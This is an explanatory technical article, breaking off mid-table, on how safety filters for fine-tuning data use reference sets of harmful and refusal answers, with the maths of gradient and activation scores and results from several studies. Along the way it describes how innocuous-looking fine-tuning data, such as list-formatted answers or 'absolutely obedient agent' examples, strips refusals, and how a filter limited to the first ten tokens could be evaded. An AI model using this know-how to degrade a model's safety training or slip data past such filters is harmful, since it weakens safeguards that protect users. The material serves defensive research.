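# How the choice of reference examples affects safety filters for fine-tuning data

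## What does a safety data filter do with its reference examples?

A safety data filter screens fine-tuning data and removes the examples likely to make a language model less safe. Several recent filters start with a set of examples whose effect on a model is already known, usually harmful requests followed by answers that comply, and look for training data that would change the model in a similar way. Many papers call these known examples "anchors", which means the same thing as "reference set".

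In pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning comes later and uses far less data, typically prompts paired with the answers the trainer wants. It adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make those answers more probable. A hospital might fine-tune a model on medical questions, and a software firm might fine-tune one on its own code. Developers also use fine-tuning for refusal training, in which they train the model on examples of declining harmful requests. They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. A model with this training will usually refuse a request for help with stealing someone's identity.

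Later fine-tuning can undo a model's refusals because it adjusts the same parameters that produce them. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models that were current at the time, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the responses from 1 to 5 for harm. In a fairly obvious attack, fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples raised the share of responses with the worst rating from 1.8% to 88.8%.

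Ordinary data also raised the share. One pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, raised it from 5.5% to 31.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1% on the same two models. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might forget its earlier safety training, or that training for helpfulness might pull against harmlessness, but did not decide between the two. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, later called the examples responsible "safety-degrading data", meaning training examples that look harmless but weaken a model's refusals.

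### Why reading the text is not enough

The natural defence is to run the training data through a moderation tool. How well this works on openly harmful data depends mostly on the quality of the tool. Qi and colleagues tested 100 harmful answers, of which OpenAI's moderation service flagged 21 and GPT-4 with a scoring rubric flagged all 100. They also wrote ten examples in which the model plays an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out innocent tasks. None of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged any of these, yet fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Alpaca and Dolly are even harder to filter, because nobody wrote them to do damage and they usually contain nothing to flag.

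An item's content gives some indication of how much damage it will do to a model's safety. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used Llama-Guard-3-8B, a classifier that detects unsafe text, to rank the items in Alpaca and Dolly, and fine-tuned three models on the 1,000 items rated most likely to be unsafe. It measured damage by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model answers, with the same classifier as judge. In all 18 combinations of model, dataset and test, these items did more damage than 1,000 random ones. In 17 of the 18, they did less damage than the items picked by the paper's proposed comparison filter.

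The classifier's ranking goes badly wrong at the bottom. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the 1,000 Dolly items that the classifier rated safest raised the model's attack success rate from 12.75% to 66.75% on DirectHarm4, a set of plainly worded harmful requests. Fine-tuning the same model on the 1,000 items that the comparison filter rated safest lowered the rate to 2%.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, ran the contest at a more realistic scale, on the 939,343 examples of the public training mixture Tulu 3. One filter was a language model, Qwen 3 8B, that graded every example for unsafe content. When they removed the worst-graded fifth and trained the small model Llama 3.2 1B on the remainder, 39.0% of attacks succeeded, against 38.0% with no filtering at all. A comparison filter that removed the same amount brought the figure down to 30.3%. (These attacks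 append an optimised string of characters to each harmful request, and HarmBench's classifier judged the responses.)

A safety data filter needs to detect how training on an example changes the model. One could measure this directly by fine-tuning on each small batch of data and testing the result, but that would take too much compute for all but very small datasets. A filter can instead start with reference examples that are known to damage refusals, describe how each one acts on the model, and look for training data with similar descriptions. The reference examples determine what such a filter treats as unsafe, because it has no built-in definition.

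### From a reference set to a flagged set

Later papers on safety data filters use an experiment from *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) as a baseline. The experiment uses Llama-2-7B-Chat and two training datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, from which He and colleagues first removed, by keyword, any entries with openly harmful content or refusals. Their procedure has five steps, and most later filters keep the same outline.

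1. Choose the reference set. He and colleagues took the 100 harmful request-and-answer pairs that Qi and colleagues had sampled from Anthropic's red-teaming data, a record of people trying to draw harmful output from a model. They call this collection Pure-Bad. From its "illegal activities" items they picked 10 at random. These are the harmful references. The safe references are the same 10 requests with safe answers, which came from an already aligned model.

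2. Compute features. The filter turns every example, in the reference set and in the training data alike, into a long list of numbers. A gradient feature is the parameter change that training on that one example would cause; He and colleagues compute it over only the first 10 tokens (words or word fragments) of the answer, on the reasoning that an answer's opening usually reveals whether the model is refusing. A representation feature is the model's internal activation vector for the example, taken here at the last token of the answer. It is much cheaper, because nobody has to work out a parameter change.

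3. Average. The filter averages the gradient features of the harmful references into one vector and those of the safe references into another, so that each training item needs two comparisons however large the reference set is. The representation version of the method skips this step. It compares training items with each harmful reference in turn and uses no safe references.

4. Score and rank. An item scores high if its gradient feature resembles the harmful average and does not resemble the safe one.

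5. Cut. The items above some threshold form the flagged set, which a filter would remove. He and colleagues flagged the top 100, to match the size of Pure-Bad.

The last step, choosing how much data to remove, matters a good deal. Reddy and colleagues varied the share of data that their filter removed before training Llama 3.2 1B. The attack success rate fell from 38.0% with no removal to 35.0% when the filter removed 5% of the data, 33.7% at 10% and 30.3% at 20%, but rose to 39.0% at 40%. They interpret this to mean that, past some point, a filter runs out of damaging data and starts to remove examples that support safety.

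### What the 100 flagged items did

To test the ranking, He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on only the 100 flagged items, then gave it the 520 harmful requests in the AdvBench benchmark. GPT-3.5 rated each response from 1 to 5, and ASR here is the share that got a 5. ASR was 0% before fine-tuning. The figures below are averages over five training runs, with the standard deviation in brackets.

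| Fine-tuning data | Alpaca, ASR | Dolly, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random items | 13.0% (8.6) | 8.2% (5.0) |
| 100 items, representation features | 71.0% (2.0) | 31.8% (6.0) |
| 100 items, gradient features | 66.5% (5.5) | 53.3% (17.4) |
| Whole dataset | 34.6% (9.2) | 44.8% (8.2) |

Fine-tuning on the 100 openly harmful items of Pure-Bad gave 65.8%, so 100 harmless-looking Alpaca items did about as much damage. Neither kind of feature does better on both datasets. The gradient result on Dolly, 53.3%, varies widely between runs, so it is less reliable than the Alpaca figures. The whole-dataset row used a different training schedule (one pass with large batches, against five passes with small ones), so it is only a rough comparison.

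The flagged items are mundane. With the "illegal activities" references, 45 of the 100 Alpaca items that the gradient method ranks highest ask for a list, such as five activities to keep children occupied. Maths questions are also common. To test whether the list format itself does harm, He and colleagues rewrote the answers to 100 random Alpaca items as lists, and ASR rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. They conjecture that refusals depend heavily on the first few words of a response, and that training on answers that open with "1." makes the model less likely to open with an apology.

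ASR also depends on the judging method. For the same model and responses, He and colleagues report an ASR of 71.0% for the representation-selected Alpaca items when GPT-3.5 was the judge, and 94.6% when they counted every response without a standard refusal phrase as a success. Figures from papers with different judges and test requests are therefore not directly comparable, and the safest comparisons are between rows of a single experiment.

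### Two tests that answer different questions

A selection test fine-tunes a model on only the flagged set to see whether the filter can find damaging data, so a high ASR counts as success. In a removal test, the model is fine-tuned on the data that remains after the flagged set is taken out, and a low ASR is better because it shows that the model kept more of its safety. He et al. ran only selection tests. Their results of 66.5% and 71.0% on Alpaca therefore measure how well the method finds harmful items, not what a user would gain by deleting them.

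A filter can do much better on the selection test than on the removal test. Zhang and colleagues ran both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Dolly, measuring attack success rate (ASR) on DirectHarm4. Fine-tuning on the 1,000 examples their filter flagged raised ASR from 11.0% to 84.75%, an excellent selection result because it shows that the filter found examples that severely damage the model's safety. For the removal test, they sampled 10,000 Dolly examples and deleted the highest-scoring fifth. ASR after fine-tuning was 80.5% without filtering and 47.0% with it. The filter helped, but the model still answered more than four times as many harmful requests as it had before fine-tuning.

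Li and colleagues saw the same contrast in a milder form. In their selection test on Alpaca, again with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DirectHarm4, the selected items produced an ASR of 49.5%, compared with 22.5% for random items, with the classifier Llama Guard 3 as judge. In their removal tests, they deleted 2,000 of 10,000 items from specialised training sets and used GPT-4o as judge. On a coding dataset, ASR was 10.25% after filtered removal and 14.5% after random removal. On a maths dataset, it was 14.5% after both.

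One reason for the gap is that some of the damage comes from items outside the flagged set. If thousands of items each weaken refusals a little, the top 1,000 can be potent while the rest together still cause most of the damage. Concentration probably matters as well. A hundred list-style answers on their own all push the model in one direction, and the same hundred scattered through 10,000 varied items may do much less, though this is an inference because none of these papers isolates the effect. A selection test takes little compute and is sensitive, so it is good for comparing two scoring methods. Someone deciding whether to deploy a filter needs the removal test, with random removal of the same amount as the control.

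### The reference sets in use

The reference set defines what a filter looks for, but there is no settled view of what belongs in it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality and composition of its reference data, and they leave the choice of better references to future work. Reddy and colleagues list as a limitation that they tried only their own reference set.

The reference sets differ in kind as well as size. Reddy and colleagues use tens of thousands of unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public dataset that marks answers as safe or unsafe, and sort them into clusters instead of averaging them into one vector. *Two to Tango* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses no harmful answers. Its filter picks out safe answers that the model reproduces badly and that conflict with the task at hand, then favours training items whose gradients agree with those of the safe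 answers.

Baseline results need checking for the same reason. Li and colleagues reran the method of He and colleagues with their own 100 reference pairs, and Reddy and colleagues reran it with SafeRLHF requests that have both a safe and an unsafe answer. Neither rerun used the method's original 10 requests as references.

| Filter | Harmful references | Safe references | Harm categories | Source |
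|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 10 | Same 10 requests, safe answers (gradient version only) | Illegal activities | Pure-Bad, from Anthropic's red-teaming data |
| Li and colleagues | 100 | Same 100 requests, refusals | 20 listed, 5 items from each; some overlap | Training data of Circuit Breaker, a defence against jailbreaks |
| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | Same 100 requests, refusals | Several | Pure-Bad |
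| Reddy and colleagues | 43,469 | None | Broad, no selection by category | SafeRLHF |
| Chen and colleagues | None | A tenth of a larger pool, chosen afresh on each pass through the data | Vary with the training task | Anthropic's HH-RLHF data |

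## How do the reference examples enter the score?

A gradient filter scores a training item by estimating how one step of training on it would change the model's probability of giving the answers in the reference set. A short calculus derivation gives this estimate and also shows how changing the reference set can change the ranking of training items.

### One training step

The loss on an example measures how improbable its answer is under the model, so the loss is low when the model would readily give that answer. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, and each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training lowers the loss by moving every parameter a little against its gradient. Write θ for the parameters, g(z) for the gradient of the loss on a training item z, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After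 one step on z, the parameters are

θ′ = θ − η g(z)

Now take another example, z′, such as a harmful request with an answer that complies. The step on z also changes the loss on z′, because both losses depend on the same parameters. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line over a short distance, gives

loss(z′; θ′) ≈ loss(z′; θ) + g(z′) · (θ′ − θ)

The dot stands for the dot product: multiply the matching entries of two lists and add up the results. Putting in the value of θ′ − θ and rearranging gives

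loss(z′; θ) − loss(z′; θ′) ≈ η g(z) · g(z′)

So training on z lowers the loss on z′ by about the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. With only two parameters, a learning rate of 0.01, g(z) = (3, 1) and g(z′) = (2, −1), the dot product is 5 and the loss on z′ falls by about 0.05. A negative dot product would mean that the loss on z′ rises. (The actual parameter change is −η g(z), not g(z), but reversing the sign of both vectors leaves their dot product alone, so filters work with g directly.)

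Garima, Liu and colleagues built TracIn, which uses this calculation to trace a model's predictions back to its training examples (*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, 2020). TracIn adds up the dot products over all of training, or in practice at a few saved checkpoints, typically three to twenty (*Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, 2024). Using only some checkpoints can make the estimate less accurate (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research).

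He and colleagues go further and compute the gradients once, before fine-tuning begins. This is hard to avoid if the filter runs before training, but the estimate strictly covers only the first step, taken on a single item. Real fine-tuning takes many steps and averages the gradients over a batch of items in each. When He and colleagues fine-tuned on 100 flagged items from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, batches of 10 or 20 did far more damage than batches of 50. They think this is reasonable, since small batches are closer to the single-item step that the score estimates.

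The score predicts the loss on the reference answers, which is not itself what a developer cares about. He and colleagues acknowledge that a lower loss may not correspond to a higher attack success rate. The prediction is also useful only if the references fairly represent the harmful requests that people will actually send.

### Scaling, and the first ten tokens

A raw dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as their directions. *LESS* (2024), the method for choosing instruction data that He and colleagues adapted, reports that longer answers have smaller gradients, so ranking by raw dot products favours short answers. Cosine similarity avoids this by scaling both vectors to length 1 before taking the dot product. Training on data chosen by raw dot products gave markedly worse results than training on data chosen by cosine similarity, and sometimes worse results than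 random choice. Very large gradients can also make a few outliers look far more influential than they are, a problem that *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) attributes to earlier work on influence scores.

He and colleagues found the same bias towards short items and scaled the gradients to counter it. But after scaling, the score no longer estimates how much the loss will change, only whether the item pushes in the right direction. An item that the model already reproduces almost perfectly has a tiny gradient and would barely move the parameters, yet its scaled score can rank as high as any other.

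The other adjustment is to cut answers at ten tokens, in both the references and the training data. When He and colleagues cut them at five tokens, the attack success rate after fine-tuning on the flagged set was 44.8%, compared with 54.8% at ten. *LESS* suggests a reason a cut might help. Only some tokens in an answer give useful gradients, so it may be better to average over a few.

Because of the cut, only the opening of each reference example affects the score. Many of the safe references in this method begin with some version of "I cannot fulfill your request", and a harmful reference contributes only its first few words. Two reference sets about quite different crimes would probably look more alike over ten tokens than over whole answers, although none of these papers measured this.

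Li and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both object to the cut. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could write answers with ten innocent tokens followed by harmful ones. They also think that gradient similarity works less well on long sequences, so a longer window has a drawback too. Reddy and colleagues found that reading fewer tokens per example was effective on a maths task, but they took gradients over the full text because they thought the method was unlikely to carry over to longer documents.

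### Two averages become one vector

Write h for the average gradient of the harmful references and s for the average gradient of the safe ones. The two-sided score of a training item z is

g(z) · h − g(z) · s

The dot product distributes over subtraction, so this is the same as

g(z) · d, where d = h − s

The references affect the ranking only through d, however many there are. Zhang and colleagues describe the method in this form, as an inner product with a single "anchor" made from the difference. Only the direction of d matters, since making it longer multiplies every score by the same number. Two reference sets with no text in common will therefore produce identical rankings if their d vectors point the same way. If the directions differ, the rankings will differ too, even if both sets look equally sensible to a human reader.

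Two reference sets can give similar vectors d and still rank training items differently. Suppose that gradients had only two entries, and that one reference set gives d = (0.8, 0.6) while another gives d = (0.6, 0.8). The cosine similarity of these vectors is 0.96, which is an angle of about 16 degrees. With the first d, a training item with gradient (1, 0) scores 0.8 and one with gradient (0, 1) scores 0.6. With the second d, the scores are swapped, so a filter that could remove only one item would remove a different one.

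A third item at (0.7, 0.7) scores 0.98 with either d and ranks first both times. Changing the references tends to move items near the cutoff and leave those with a wide margin where they are.

Margins in real data seem to be narrow. He and colleagues report that list-style items had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to the harmful gradients and GSM8K items 0.01, while random selections averaged about −0.04. These averages measure similarity only to the harmful gradients, so they do not show how any one item's score would move. But if whole types of data differ by only a few hundredths, a modest rotation of d could plausibly change much of the flagged set.

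### What the safe references cancel

The subtraction is useful because the safe references answer the same requests as the harmful ones. Suppose gradients had three entries, where the first represents complying versus refusing and the third represents the subject of the request. (The entries of real gradients don't have such clear meanings.) Let the harmful average be (1, 0, 2) and the safe average (−1, 0, 2). The third entries match because both sets respond to the same requests. A one-sided score uses the harmful average alone, while the two-sided score uses the difference d = (2, 0, 0), where the subject entry is zero.

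| Training item | Gradient | One-sided score | Two-sided score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares only the references' subject | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Moves the model towards complying | (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| Refuses a harmful request | (−1, 0, 2) | 3 | −2 |

The one-sided score ranks the item about the same subject above the item that does the damage, and the two-sided score reverses that order. The refusal is a worse case because it gets the highest one-sided score of all, although it is the kind of example a safety filter should keep. Scaling its gradient to length 1 lowers its score from 3 to about 1.3, which is still above the damaging item's score.

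Something like this may happen in practice. The one-sided gradient filter of Reddy and colleagues removed 39.4% of the WildJailbreak part of Tulu 3, a collection of jailbreak-style prompts with answers, against 20% of the mixture overall. One of the removed examples they print is a harmful request with a plain refusal. This is weak evidence, since their content grader also removed 32.8% of the same part, and the gradient filter did lower attack success overall. He and colleagues compared the two scores directly, and including the safe references gave much better results in their selection tests on Alpaca and Dolly.

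The subject cancels out only because both sets of answers respond to the same requests. If the safe answers responded to different requests, their average might be (−1, 2, 0). Then d would be (2, −2, 2), and the subject would affect the score again. The item that shares only the subject and the item that moves the model towards complying would both score 2.

Matching the requests also doesn't remove other differences between the two sets of answers. If the harmful answers are long and numbered while the refusals are a single sentence, d also includes length and numbering. Some of that may be real signal, given how much damage list-style answers do, and some may be an accident of how someone assembled the reference set, but the score can't separate the two.

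### Scores built from activations

Representation filters follow the same steps but use activations instead of gradients. Each layer of a language model produces a vector for every token, so the designer has to choose which layer and which token to read. He et al. use the final layer at the last token. The two later representation filters use measurements to choose a layer.

Li and colleagues call their filter LARF. To find a layer they call "safety-sensitive", they used an uncensored language model to generate 110 harmless instructions that sound dangerous, with phrases like "kill time", which a cautious model sometimes refuses by mistake. They then scaled the parameters of one layer at a time up or down by 10% or 20% and counted the refusals each time. To calculate a layer's sensitivity, they took the difference in refusals between the scaled-up and scaled-down versions, divided it by the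 size of the change (0.1 or 0.2), and kept the larger of the two results.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the 13th layer had the highest value, 370, which corresponds to a gap of 37 refusals out of 110 for the smaller change, or 74 for the larger one. The 13th layer was also highest on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the 18th was highest on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. As a check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on the top 1,000 Alpaca items ranked using each layer from the 11th to the 31st, and the items selected using the 13th layer did the most damage.

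The reference set enters only after this. At the chosen layer, LARF reads the activation at the token that marks the end of the answer, and averages these activations over the 100 harmful references to get a vector u and over the 100 safe references to get a vector v. A training item with activation r scores

cos(r, u) − cos(r, v)

Cosine similarity divides each vector by its length. If a hat marks a vector scaled to length 1, the score is r̂ · (û − v̂), which is again a dot product with a single vector. But this vector, the difference of the scaled averages, can point in a quite different direction from the plain difference u − v. For example, if u = (3, 4) and v = (0, 1), the plain difference is (3, 3), which counts both entries equally as signs of harm. The scaled difference is (0.6, −0.2), which counts the second entry as a slight sign of safety. The two differences point in the same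 direction when u and v have the same length, so the size of the effect depends on the references and the layer.

The 1,000 Alpaca items that LARF ranked highest on Llama 3 averaged 354 tokens, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. Li and colleagues suggest this is because models usually refuse in a few words, and training on long, point-by-point answers disrupts that habit. The reference set could also contribute. Refusals tend to be short and harmful instructions long, so a comparison between them may favor length itself.

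Zhang and colleagues start from the idea that ordinary fine-tuning leaves a model able to recognise harmful requests but makes it more compliant in general. Their filter, DataShield, measures how far each item would push the model towards compliance. It averages the activations over all the tokens of each reference answer. The "compliance vector" at a given layer is the mean of these averages for the complying answers minus the mean for the refusals.

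DataShield then picks the layer where this vector best separates the two groups. For each layer, it divides the spread between the groups along the compliance vector by the total spread along that vector. The ratio is close to 1 when each group is tight and the two are far apart. DataShield chose layer 14 for both Llama models and layer 19 for Qwen2.5, in each case one layer higher than LARF's choice. These may be the same layers numbered differently, because LARF reads the output of its chosen layer, which is the input to the next.

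DataShield uses its reference examples both to choose the layer and to set the direction, so a new reference set could change both. In LARF, a new reference set changes only the direction, because the layer is chosen using the 110 instructions.

The final score is a difference on the training item's side:

(activation for the dataset's answer − activation for the model's own answer) · compliance vector

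where the compliance vector has length 1. Suppose a dataset's answer sits at 5 along the compliance direction and the model's own answer to the same prompt would have sat at 4.5. The item scores 0.5. Another item with its answer at 3, where the model's own would have been at 1, scores 2 and ranks higher. Subtracting the model's own answer takes out much of what comes from the prompt, in the way that pairing the references takes out the subject of the request.

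Generating the model's own answer to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so DataShield uses the activation at the last token of the prompt instead. To support this shortcut, Zhang and colleagues took seven datasets with both complying and refusing answers, compared each dataset's average score with a compliance rating from GPT-4, and found a correlation above 0.9 on all three models. This supports the direction, but the correlation is between averages, and accepting and refusing differ greatly. It is much weaker evidence that the score can order two ordinary Dolly items, which the filter has to do.

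### Averaging, nearest neighbours and clusters

All the two-sided filters above average their references before comparing items with them. He and colleagues do this partly to save computation and partly because single gradients are noisy. Averaging the vectors first is equivalent to comparing an item with every reference and then averaging the scores. An item therefore scores well if it is fairly similar to the references on the whole, even if it is not especially close to any of them.

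The representation version of He and colleagues' method uses nearest-neighbour matching, which keeps the references separate and selects the training items closest to each one. Their one-sided gradient score is less clear, because the methods section of their paper describes it as the same matching procedure with gradients, while the results section describes a ranking by similarity to the average.

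Averaging and nearest-neighbour matching give different results when the references disagree. Suppose nine references have the vector (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). Their average is (0.9, 0.1), so under averaging a training item at (1, 0) scores 0.9 and an item at (0, 1) scores 0.1. Under nearest-neighbour matching, both items match a reference perfectly, and the filter would flag both. Averaging is the better choice if the odd reference is a labelling mistake, but if it is the only example of some rare kind of harm, averaging gives that harm almost no weight.

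If every reference vector has length 1, replacing one of ten moves their average by at most 0.2, and replacing one of 100 moves it by at most 0.02. Small edits therefore change an average little, but references that point in opposite directions cancel, so a large, varied set can have a short average that represents none of its members well. With nearest-neighbour matching, references don't cancel, but each one accounts for its own share of the flagged set, so swapping one of ten can replace up to a tenth of what the filter removes.

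Reddy and colleagues group harmful references with similar gradients into clusters and compare each training example only with the centre of each cluster, called its centroid. Comparing every Tulu 3 example with every reference would take about 41 billion comparisons. The score against a centroid is the average of the scores against the cluster's members, scaled by the lengths of the vectors, and each example takes the score of its closest cluster. To reduce computation and storage, they compute gradients only for the last four blocks of the model and store 64 numbers per layer.

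The number of clusters is then another setting to choose. With one cluster the method is plain averaging, and with as many clusters as references it is a form of nearest-neighbour matching. A new type of harm can keep its own direction if it gets its own cluster, but if there are too few clusters it will be grouped with other references and lose that direction. Because of the scaling, a loose cluster of unrelated references counts as much as a tight one. This filter has no safe references, so clustering does not cancel the subject of the request. In principle one could pair each harmful cluster with the average of its own safe answers, but none of these filters does.

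It is unclear how much the choice matters in practice. Reddy and colleagues' clustered filter did better than their rerun of the averaged method on every model they tried, but the rerun also used safe references and the clustered filter did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of clustering.

### Reference data as a training target

*SEAL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses reference data as a goal for the filtered data. It gives each training item a weight and searches for weights such that a model fine-tuned on the weighted data also has a low loss on a set of safe examples. During the search, it trains a main model on the safe examples and the weighted items, and an auxiliary model on the weighted items alone. If the main model fits an item worse than the auxiliary model does, the item probably conflicts with the safe set, and its weight goes down. For a single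 small training step, this comparison amounts to a dot product between the item's gradient and the average safe gradient. Over a longer run, an item's weight also depends on the other items in the data, which a fixed reference vector can't capture. The safe set in the main experiments was 112,000 ordinary instructions with answers, not refusals. Li and colleagues object that a set of that size will inevitably include some safety-degrading data, which then becomes part of the goal.

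## What do the safe examples add to the harmful ones?

A filter with no safe references can only flag training items that resemble harmful answers, and that resemblance predicts damage poorly. The best evidence comes from He et al. and Li et al., who each ran their own filter with and without safe references.

### The same filter with and without refusals

He et al. ranked Alpaca and Dolly by gradient score twice, once against the harmful references alone and once with the safe references subtracted. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on the 100 items at each end of each ranking. The table gives the ASR on AdvBench, with GPT-3.5 as judge, averaged over five training runs (standard deviation in brackets). Fine-tuning on 100 random items gave an ASR of 13.0% for Alpaca and 8.2% for Dolly.

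| Score | Alpaca, top 100 | Alpaca, bottom 100 | Dolly, top 100 | Dolly, bottom 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided | 46.6% (17.2) | 53.1% (10.5) | 4.9% (1.2) | 47.9% (16.1) |
| Two-sided | 66.5% (5.5) | 3.8% (1.3) | 53.3% (17.4) | 17.5% (12.0) |

If a ranking works, its top group does more damage than random items and its bottom group does less. The one-sided ranking of Alpaca meets only the first condition. Its bottom 100 items, the ones least like harmful answers, gave four times the ASR of random items and about the same ASR as the top 100. On Dolly, the one-sided ranking is reversed, with the bottom group doing more damage than the top. This is a serious fault because a filter keeps the bottom of its ranking. A developer who deleted the top-scoring Dolly items would lose harmless data and keep a group that, on its own, raised the model's ASR from 0% to 47.9%.

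He and colleagues suspect that the one-sided score misses some other factor that raises ASR. A little algebra suggests where to look. Let m be the midpoint between the harmful average h and the safe average s, and let d = h − s as before. Then h = m + d/2, so

g(z) · h = g(z) · m + ½ g(z) · d

The one-sided score is therefore half the two-sided score plus the item's similarity to the midpoint, which reflects what the complying and refusing answers share, such as the subject of the requests. If similarity to the midpoint varies more from item to item than similarity to d, it determines the ranking, and damaging items can land at either end. That would explain a scrambled order, but not why both ends of the Alpaca ranking were worse than random. One guess is that the items at the extremes are unusually alike, so that 100 of them push the model in one direction.

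Subtracting the safe references corrected the inverted ranking on both datasets, though less convincingly on Dolly, where the bottom group's 17.5% is still above the random figure. Two later reruns of the two-sided gradient score gave opposite results on Dolly. In both, the researchers fine-tuned three models on the bottom 1,000 items and tested each model on three sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard 3 as judge. Li and colleagues found that these items did less damage than random ones in all nine cases, while Zhang and colleagues found that they did more in all nine. Different references could be the cause, but the training probably differed as well, since random Dolly items took Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 55.25% on DirectHarm4 in the first rerun and to 37.00% in the second.

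Li and colleagues ran the one-sided comparison with activations. At LARF's chosen layer, they scored items by cosine similarity to the harmful average alone, then fine-tuned on the top and bottom 1,000. The top group did less damage than the two-sided top group, and the bottom group did significantly more than the two-sided bottom group. After training on the two-sided bottom group, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 0.75% of DirectHarm4 requests in the Alpaca test, against 11.25% before any fine-tuning. Both effects were in the same direction in the gradient experiment, which used different features, references and models, so this is the best-supported finding about safe references.

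The representation method of He and colleagues, which uses no safe references, ranked items backwards on the maths set GSM8K. Its top 100 gave an ASR of 18.3% and its bottom 100 gave 47.3%, whereas their two-sided gradient score got the order right, with 53.4% and 19.4%. He and colleagues attribute the failure to activations, which they think predict a model's updates less well than gradients do. But the gradient score also subtracts similarity to safe examples, which the representation method does not, and this difference could explain the inversion equally well. Testing a two-sided activation score on GSM8K would separate the two explanations.

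GradSafe, a 2024 method for detecting unsafe prompts, also uses only unsafe examples as references. It pairs each prompt with the answer "Sure" and compares the resulting gradient with those of the unsafe examples. When Li and colleagues used it to rank Alpaca, the bottom 1,000 items did more damage than the top 1,000 in all nine combinations of model and test. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on DirectHarm4, the figures were 41% for the bottom items and 7.5% for the top. Zhang and colleagues saw the same inversion in six of nine combinations. On Dolly, however, GradSafe had the order right in 17 of the 18 cases across the two papers, while the one-sided gradient score of He and colleagues inverted Dolly more clearly than any other dataset. GradSafe also ignores the dataset's own answers, so the lack of safe examples may not be the only cause of its failures. Still, nobody could have predicted from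 the references alone which dataset a one-sided score would get wrong.

### Does the wording of the refusals matter?

He and colleagues use two styles of safe reference. The uniform ones mostly open with the same stock refusal, while the varied ones avoid the request in other ways, such as explaining why nobody should answer it. The main experiments used both styles. In a side experiment with ten hate-speech requests as the harmful references, they tried each style separately and both together. The training items probably came from Alpaca, since the examples they print for hate-speech references do.

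| Safe references | Top 100, ASR | Bottom 100, ASR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform refusals | 34.8% (19.8) | 6.7% (3.2) | 28.1 |
| Varied refusals | 24.1% (18.4) | 6.9% (4.9) | 17.2 |
| Both | 40.2% (12.2) | 11.1% (7.7) | 29.1 |

He and colleagues conclude that the ranking is more useful and reliable with the combined set. That set has the most damaging top group but also the most damaging bottom group, and the gap between the two is only one point wider than with uniform refusals alone.

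The spread between runs is a bigger problem. Each row averages five runs, so the standard error of a top-group figure (the standard deviation divided by the square root of five) is about 9 points for uniform refusals, 8 for varied ones and 5 for both combined. The 10.7-point difference between uniform and varied refusals is smaller than its standard error of about 12. The largest difference, 16.1 points between the combined set and the varied refusals, is about 1.6 standard errors, and with so few runs it would need to be about 2.4 to pass the usual 5% test. With this much noise, it would take roughly 50 runs per row to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 10.7 points.

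Even that understates the uncertainty, because the five runs differ only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Each row uses one draw of ten requests and one set of refusals, and a new draw of either could change the figures again.

The experiment can't show which of the three kinds of wording works best, but the ranking comes out in the right order with any of them. Together with the earlier results, this suggests that having some refusals to subtract matters more than how they are worded, although the table has no one-sided row for hate speech.

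The wording of the safe examples may still matter. The gradient score uses only the first ten tokens of each answer, so if ten safe examples open in nearly the same way, their average gradient is largely the gradient of one stock phrase. An item then looks safe if training on it would make that phrase more likely. Varied refusals avoid this, but their gradients may partly cancel when averaged, leaving a weak signal.

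Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the averaging problem with a filter that is also called *DataShield*, though it is separate from Zhang and colleagues' method. They argue that a single average can't capture the several directions in which a model represents safety. They keep the pairs of harmful and safe answers, but represent each group by a subspace, which is spanned by the main directions along which the group's activations lie. An item's alignment with a subspace is the share of its activation's squared length that falls inside that subspace. For example, an activation of (3, 4) has a squared length of 25, so its alignment with the first axis is 9/25, or 0.36. An item's score is its alignment with the harmful subspace minus its alignment with the safe one.

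A direction that belongs to both subspaces still cancels, as it does with averages, and each style of refusal can keep its own direction. However, squaring loses the sign. An activation of (−3, 4) also gets 0.36, so the score doesn't distinguish movement along a direction from movement against it. On Alpaca, this filter left four models safer than LARF or the method of He and colleagues did. But the filter also pools scores from three source models, so the result doesn't show how much the subspaces contributed.

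### What a one-sided filter does with refusals

Reddy and colleagues' filter uses no safe references, yet it made models harder to attack, so a score based only on harmful references can be useful. When the filter removes 20% of the data overall, the share it removes varies widely across the parts of Tulu 3, as the table shows for ten of them. The last column gives the shares removed by the content grader when it also removes 20% overall.

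| Part of Tulu 3 | Gradient filter | Content grader |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (safety data) | 41.0% | 44.3% |
| WildJailbreak (safety data) | 39.4% | 32.8% |
| No Robots | 31.9% | 20.2% |
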